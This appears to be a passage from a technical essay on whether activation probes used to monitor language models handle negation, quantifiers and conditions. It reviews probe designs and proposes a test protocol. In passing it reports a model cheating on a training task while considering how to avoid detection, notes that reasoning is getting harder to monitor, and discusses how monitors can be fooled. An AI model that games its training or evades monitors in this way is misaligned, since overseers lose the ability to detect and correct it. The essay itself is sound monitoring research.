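The signs make PC negative if the probe scores the safe statement higher with one ending and the harmful statement higher with the other. Both metrics are ideally zero. The first three rows below are the paper's illustrations, and the last shows a probe that has learned nothing.

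| Probe | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Knows nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both metrics give nearly the same values for a consistently harmful preference as for a consistently safe one, and a useless probe gets a perfect PC. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore insist on reading both alongside accuracy, the share of statements the probe correctly classifies as harmful or safe.

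Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers in the models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of the layers in the smaller models. Instruction-tuned models generally had higher accuracy and fewer contradictions than their base versions.

The control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", as in "Black people are ttt inferior". In the larger models, PC changed by an average of 0.274 and CI by 0.322. The differences between negated pairs and pairs with freer wording were much smaller, at 0.030 for PC and 0.073 for CI. These averages include only results above a minimum accuracy.

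The control shows that the probes' scores in these models depend on "not", but not that the models use the word to reverse a claim, because replacing it with "ttt" also breaks the grammar. When the researchers tried other strings, the size of the effect varied, and a row of slashes disrupted the metrics most. A real word that fits the sentence without negating it, like the "indeed" in Zhou's prompts about amphibians, would be a better replacement.

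The dataset controls well for the word "not", which occurs in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting it. But many pairs differ in more than negation. The counterpart of "Women are not suited for leadership roles" is "Women excel in leadership roles", and a probe could tell those apart by the warm tone of "excel". The averages also combine harmful statements that contain "not" with harmful ones that don't, so we can't tell from them whether a probe fails on one of these groups.

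The study tests negated claims about groups. It includes no requests, prohibitions or protective acts, so it doesn't show how a harm probe would score "Do not check the gas tap".

### Judging "should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun's audit found that small open models endorse acts far more often under "should not", but the raw answers suggest a different reading. A model with a settled view of an act should agree with exactly one of "They should" and "They should not", so its two rates of agreement should add up to about 100%. The sum could be lower if models considered many acts optional, but human coders found that judgment in only one of 198 answers.

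| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models mostly disagreed with whatever they read. Either a habit of answering "disagree" to unpleasant proposals or a failure to process the "not" would produce this pattern. The required format may have contributed, since models had to state a decision before giving reasons. In 32% of the human-coded answers from small models, the reasons contradicted the decision, compared with 3 to 5% for the other groups.

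One example in the paper suggests that small models understood the negation, although Elkins and Chun describe them as ignoring it. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the models approved of firing 100% of the time under both wordings. The scoring counts disagreement with "should not fire" as approval, so a model that understood both sentences would produce equal rates.

Commercial models were also affected. In a scenario where a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery, the US models' measured approval of robbery rose from 40% with "should" to 98% with "should not". Letting a model reason first may help. Across all the wordings tested, Grok 4.1's approval of an act typically varied by 47 percentage points without reasoning and by 20 with it. The companion audit *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, which covers 23 models, also reports that reasoning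 helped in some cases but not all.

### Harm that depends on a condition

The same audit includes conditional wordings, such as the proposal that the repairman should "not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". Small open models rejected such proposals every time, which the scoring treats as 100% approval of the robbery. But a model could also reject the sentence because it recommends not saving a child. Human coders found that 46% of the answers counted as approval under this wording did not genuinely approve of the robbery, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle "if".

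There seems to be no published test of a harm probe on pairs like "Restart the press if the guard is closed" and "Restart the press unless the guard is closed". Even a probe that interpreted both correctly would need information about whether the guard is closed. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) compares safety checks given only an AI agent's proposed action with a language model also given the state of the system. Llama Guard 4, a dedicated safety classifier given only the action, scored 50% on the study's control cases.

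A probe could have an advantage over such checks. If the agent's context already includes a report on the guard, attention can carry that information to the tokens where the agent proposes to restart the press. It is an open question whether models then combine the report with the condition in a form that a weighted sum can detect.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and can refuse a harmless one. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At this second position, the activations for harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with those for harmless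 requests it accepted.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

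The harmfulness result is more convincing than the refusal result. Models use "No" to refuse, so steering towards refusal would make "No" more likely whether or not the model represented the instruction as harmful. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers accept that their refusal direction may do little more than trigger such words.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the distinction to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS, in which the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of only 0.16. Across the four models examined, refusal appeared to depend on harm in two and on broader moral content in one. The result for the fourth was unclear.

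None of these experiments compares sentences that endorse and prohibit harmful acts with sentences that endorse and prohibit protective ones, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions could still partly represent dangerous topics. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that their harmfulness probe detects more than topic. It also helped to identify harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, many of which presumably sound alarming.

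### Does detecting a harmful request predict a safe answer?

In an example from *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model declines. A probe for harmful requests gives the prompt 0.998, and a separate probe for unsafe replies gives it 0.069. Both scores are correct, but using the first to predict the model's behaviour here would give the wrong answer.

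In an earlier part of the audit, probes reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for detecting harmful requests but 0.83 for predicting unsafe replies. That set-up was flawed because item numbers in the prompts correlated with the labels. Li and colleagues then fixed the numbering, avoided splitting related requests between the training and test data, and trained new linear probes directly on whether replies were safe. Using only the prompt, the new probe for Llama had an AUROC of 0.983 overall and 0.973 among harmful requests. Probes for three other models had AUROCs between 0.889 and 0.938.

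A probe trained on responses can therefore use activations to predict how a model will respond before it writes a word. The labels came from other language models, so the probes may share some of those models' mistakes. Predicting what an agent will do seems harder. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports negative results for three methods of detecting harmful text or actions in advance.

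Because of this distinction, an operator has to decide which error matters when a sentence is negated. If a user writes "Do not tell me how to mix the liquids", a high score from a probe for dangerous topics does not indicate whether the reply will contain the recipe.

### When a cheap first filter is good enough

Defenders of simple probes can reply that a first filter doesn't need to handle negation. If it flags a safety notice, a second check by a language model can interpret the notice correctly and let it through. Ignoring negation can even help catch disguised requests. Someone who wants a recipe for toxic gas may ask for a detailed list of steps that nobody should ever follow, and a topic detector would still flag the request.

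This reply works if every flagged text gets a second reading and the errors that matter are false alarms. The cascade that Kramár and colleagues describe only partly meets the first condition, because it sends only texts with middle scores to the language model. A topic detector may score a prohibition such as "Do not mix the two cleaning liquids" high enough for the system to block it outright. Sending all high-scoring texts to the language model as well would fix this, but the model would have to run more often.

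No such change helps with "Do not check the gas tap". The text contains nothing alarming, so a topic detector gives it a low score and it never reaches the language model. Such misses may be rare enough to accept in a chatbot that only has to withhold recipes for weapons. They matter more when a monitor checks instructions to machines, medical advice or an AI agent's commands, because an instruction to skip a precaution can be as dangerous as one to do something reckless.

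False alarms can also affect mainly a small group of people. Suppose 1% of harmless messages are warnings about what not to do, and a filter flags all of these but no other harmless messages. Its false positive rate is only 1%, but it stops every such warning from a nurse, safety officer or moderator.

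## Readouts that can carry more logical structure

Developers can improve a monitor that misses "Do not check the gas tap" by training its linear probe on better examples or by replacing the probe with a readout that computes more than a weighted sum.

| Readout | What it can use | Extra cost for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with balanced training data | A weighted sum of one activation | None |
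| Polynomial probe | Products of an activation's entries | Small |
| Attention-based probe | Many tokens, with learned weights | Small |
| Prompted probe | The model's response to a question about the text | At least one more pass through the model |
| Propositional probe | Links between pairs of tokens | Comparing the pairs |
| Activation-to-text tool | A written description of an activation | A second model has to write it |

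Linear probes trained on both affirmative and negated examples have done well on short factual statements. Researchers have mostly tested the other readouts on tasks where negation matters little, so the case for using them on logical words is still largely theoretical.

### Balanced data for a linear probe

The cheapest remedy is to write training texts in which no single word predicts the label.

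| What varies | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Content and polarity | Do not mix the two cleaning liquids. Check the gas tap. | Mix the two cleaning liquids. Do not check the gas tap. |
| Content and quantifier | None of the berries is poisonous, so help yourself. All of the berries are edible, so help yourself. | All of the berries are poisonous, so help yourself. None of the berries is edible, so help yourself. |
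| Condition and connecting word | Restart the press if the guard is closed. Restart the press unless the guard is open. | Restart the press if the guard is open. Restart the press unless the guard is closed. |

In each row, "not", "none", "unless" and the words for the hazard appear equally often on both sides, so a probe that gives each word a score and adds up the scores can't separate the two sides. Bürger's two-direction method and the contrastive training in *The Illusion of Intent* rely on the same principle. Von Klinski and colleagues also used it to fix truth probes that had been detecting obedience instead of truth, by adding examples in which only false answers followed the instruction.

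But new training data changes the probe's weights, not the model's activations. If a layer holds the combination a·n, balanced data trains the probe to use it and to ignore a and n. If the layer holds only a and n as separate contributions, the safe and dangerous texts have the same average activation, and the best linear probe gives every text the same score. That probe is useless even on ordinary traffic, where a topic detector might have reached an AUROC of 0.96. Developers who can't find a layer that holds a·n may do better to keep the topic detector as a first filter.

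### Products of features

A quadratic probe can compute XOR without help from earlier layers, because it may multiply entries of the activation together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend this to higher powers. Their probe starts with a linear score and adds terms of the form

λ(u·h)ᵏ

where u is a learned direction, λ is a learned weight and k is the power. A single squared term is enough for negation. Let a be the truth of the base proposition and n the polarity, as before, and take the score (a + n)²/2 − 1:

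| Sentence | a | n | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach is poisonous. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Bleach is not poisonous. | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flour is poisonous. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Flour is not poisonous. | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A quadratic readout also handles "exactly k". If a layer represents the true count c and the stated number k, the score ½ − (c − k)² is positive when they match and negative otherwise. Double negation needs a cubic readout because the truth value is a product of three signs.

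Oldfield and colleagues' probes use only 64 learned directions for each power. For an activation of 3,584 numbers, that takes about 229,000 weights, compared with about 6.4 million for a full set of pairwise products. They trained probes up to the fifth power on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. The table gives F1 scores on the test set. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

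| Model | Linear | Quadratic | Small neural network | Fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The fifth-power probe beat the linear one by less than 1.5 points on every model, although the gains reached 10 points for some kinds of harm. All the probes scored 95 to 98 on held-out prompts from the training set, so moving to the test set lowered their scores far more than the choice of probe changed them. The benchmark doesn't separate out prompts whose meaning depends on a "not", where product terms should help most.

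Two design choices could limit that help. First, Oldfield and colleagues average the activations over all tokens before multiplying. Suppose a text has two sentences, and the last token of each holds that sentence's a and n.

| Text | First sentence (a, n) | Second sentence (a, n) | Average | Average of the products a·n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach is poisonous. Flour is not poisonous. | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | +1 |
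| Bleach is not poisonous. Flour is poisonous. | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

A probe for longer texts should multiply token by token before averaging, so that the true text and the false one remain distinguishable. Averaging first makes them identical.

The second is an optional cascade, which computes the linear score first and adds the higher powers only while the result is uncertain. Oldfield and colleagues found that this often matches the full probe while using little more compute than a linear one. But if the linear part gives "Do not mix the two cleaning liquids" a 99% chance of being harmful, the cascade stops before computing the term that could correct the mistake.

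### Reading many tokens

Attention-based probes learn which tokens to read. In the version Kramár and colleagues describe, a small neural network first transforms each token's activation. Each head then takes a weighted average of values over the tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and the probe sums the heads' outputs.

Two heads are enough for a readout to reverse its judgment when "not" is present, even if the model has not combined "not" with the act at any token. The first head can read "not" when it is present and the verb otherwise, while the second always reads the verb.

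| Text | First head | Second head | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix the liquids. | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Do not mix the liquids. | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Check the tap. | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Do not check the tap. | 0 | +1 | +1 |

This works because the "not" determines whether the verb's value counts, which amounts to multiplication. The readout doesn't record which verb the "not" governs, so it could still give the wrong result for a text with two instructions and one "not".

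Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long texts. Training on long texts would help but takes more than ten times the resources, so they changed how the probe combines tokens. One new design, MultiMax, takes each head's highest value instead of an average. The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

Taking a maximum means that text added at the end can raise the highest score but never lower it. This helps catch attackers, because they can't hide a harmful request by adding harmless text after it. It is a weakness when reading safety manuals, because a condition at the end of a sentence can't lower the score set by the words before it, as in the earlier gas leak example.

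### Asking the model before reading it

Prompted probing adds a question about the text and reads the activation just before the model answers. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested it on a version of GPT-4o. In one format, the question of whether a passage contains violence appears both before and after the passage, and a linear probe reads the activation at the last token.

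The probe is still linear, but the model does more computation before the probe reads its activations. The question comes after the whole passage, so the last token can attend to every "not" and to any condition at the end. The question also prompts the model to combine them. Poulis and colleagues similarly found that some truth probes transferred better when the prompt asked whether a statement was correct.

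Tillman and Mossing tested probes for violence and harassment in expert-labelled passages, wrong answers to factual questions, and sentiment in film reviews. Prompted probes did much better than ordinary ones, especially with little training data or when the test passages differed in language or format from the training passages. Asking the model and using its answer was a reasonable baseline, but probes could do substantially better given enough labelled examples.

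This approach requires another pass through the model. Suppose a developer checks a 2,000-token conversation for ten kinds of harm, with a 40-token question for each. Putting the questions before the conversation means the model must process the conversation ten times, for a total of more than 20,000 tokens. If the questions come only at the end, the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result, for a total of 2,400 tokens.

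The wording of the question matters as much as its position. "Does the passage contain violence?" is about a topic, and the right answer for "Do not check the gas tap" is no. A monitor for instructions would need a question like "Could following this instruction put someone at risk?" Tillman and Mossing's tasks don't cross harmful and protective acts with commands and prohibitions, so nobody yet knows how much such a question would help.

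### Statements instead of scores

A single score can't express relations such as who may enter which room. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed probes that output statements instead. Given a text that introduces Greg as a nurse and Laura as a physicist, the probes should output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

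The method first uses probes at individual tokens to identify names and occupations. It then compares those tokens' activations within a small set of directions that carry binding information, and links each name to the occupation that matches it best. The monitor computes the match through this comparison, as the model's own attention does with binding vectors, so no single activation has to contain it.

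Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained the probes on simple English templates and found that they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The statements they recovered stayed true to the text in three situations where the model's answers did not: when the prompt contained a malicious instruction, when the model had a hidden backdoor, and when gender stereotypes influenced its answer. A prompted probe could be more vulnerable to malicious instructions, since the text it inspects might include instructions for answering the monitoring question.

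Once a monitor has statements, ordinary software can apply "every", "exactly two" or "unless" to them without error. For example, if the monitor recovers MayEnter(Ana, lab) and MayEnter(Bob, lab), a program can check whether every user has access. Recovering the statements is the less reliable step. The published probes cover only a fixed set of relations and simple assertions. To handle "Ana may enter the lab but not the vault", they would also have to mark each statement as asserted, denied or supposed, and there is little evidence that models store such marks in a readable form.

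### Turning activations into text

Some tools describe an activation in words without needing a list of relations in advance. The simpler ones, such as the logit lens, produce a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to estimate how an activation affects the words the model may later write. In their tests, it was better than earlier versions at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. But a list of words has no grammar, so if a lens returned "not", "certain" and "hurt" for the pill sentences, a reader couldn't tell which word governs which.

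Full sentences can express scope. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. The trained pairs recover 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

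The descriptions are somewhat related to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, converted both versions back to activations, and steered the model with the difference. The new rhyme ended in "mouse" or a similar word about half the time. Anthropic also reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions showed that it was internally considering how to avoid detection.

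These tools also produce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these claims usually fit the theme of the text but get details wrong, such as naming a king the text never mentions. This is worrying for logical words, because "not certain to hurt" and "certain not to hurt" have the same theme and differ only in a detail.

The training objective may add to the problem. Suppose polarity accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, with affirmative and negated texts equally common. Omitting the polarity from descriptions lowers the share of variance recovered by 1 percentage point. Always reversing it doubles the error along that direction, which quadruples the squared error and lowers the share by 4 points. Descriptions already miss 20 to 40% of the variance, so one could score well even with its "not" in the wrong place.

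Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic sees a growing need to monitor activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only what a model writes may therefore miss more. Lindsey considers it more urgent as a result to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations.

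### Who does the reasoning, the model or the probe?

A powerful readout can succeed at a task the model never performed. The quadratic probe in the bleach example needs only a and n to compute the sentence's truth, so its accuracy would be no evidence that the model had combined them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for a related problem. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on this task has enough capacity to memorise, so its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the model.

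Someone who runs a monitor can reply that this is a problem for scientists. If the probe flags dangerous instructions and passes safe ones, it doesn't matter for monitoring whether the model or the probe computed the effect of "not".

The reply is right about monitors that judge a text, but not about monitors meant to reveal how the model has understood a text or what it will do. Suppose an AI agent overlooks the "not" in "Do not open the valve" and is about to open it. A probe that computes the correct meaning itself will classify the instruction as safe, while a more faithful probe would reveal the agent's mistake.

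Even when a monitor only has to judge texts, there is some reason to use the model's own combination rather than one computed by the probe. A probe that learns to handle "not" from its training data may fail on "refrain from" or "under no circumstances". The model has seen those phrases in many contexts and may already treat them like "not". Experiments can test whether this advantage is real.

### A test protocol

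The following protocol would work with any of these readouts. The hard part is writing texts that differ in logic but in little else.

1. Collect at least 200 harmful acts and 200 protective ones, and write each as a command and a prohibition. Keep some acts entirely out of training. With 200 texts in a cell, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points.
2. Ask the model directly whether following each instruction could put someone at risk. Where it can't answer, a probe's failure may simply reflect the model's.
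3. Train on "do not" and "don't", then test on negators the probe has never seen, such as "never", "avoid" and "refrain from". Add a harmless word such as "indeed" to some commands, so that length doesn't reveal the negation.
4. Test double negation, as in "Do not fail to check the gas tap".
5. Test scope with pairs that contain the same words, such as "Mix the powders but not the liquids" and "Mix the liquids but not the powders", where only the liquids are dangerous together. Count how often the dangerous text scores higher.
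6. Repeat the tests at every layer and at several tokens. Choose the layer by its worst result on a validation set, not its average, and report final results on new texts.

The same steps can apply to quantifiers and conditions, with the berry and press sentences as templates. Separate results for each kind of text matter more than a high average, because different shortcuts fail on different kinds of text. The table shows the AUROC that three ideal detectors would get or, for scope, the share of pairs they would put in the right order.

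| Test | Detects only the topic | Reverses the topic score at "do not" | Detects danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prohibitions with "do not" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unseen negators | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Double negation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scope pairs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A topic detector passes the double negation test because two negations cancel out, so ignoring both gives the right answer. The test is therefore informative only for a probe that has already passed the prohibition test.

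The last step is a causal check, to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads. Take the activations h₁ for "Mix the two cleaning liquids" and h₂ for "Do not mix the two cleaning liquids", and give the first the second's reading along the probe's weights w:

h₁′ = h₁ + ((h₂·w − h₁·w) / |w|²) w

Researchers can then ask the model whether following the instruction could put someone at risk. If the model relies on this direction, its answer should move from yes towards no. For "Check the gas tap" and "Do not check the gas tap", the same operation should move the answer from no towards yes. Shifts of the same size along random directions should not cause either change. A nonlinear probe has no single direction to swap, so researchers would have to replace the whole activation, which is a weaker test because everything else in the activation changes too.

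If the answer doesn't change, the model may have stored the same information at other tokens, or it may not use that information at all, as with the counts that Dai and Fan could read but not steer. An operator could still use such a probe to filter incoming instructions, but shouldn't rely on it to predict whether an agent will obey the "not".
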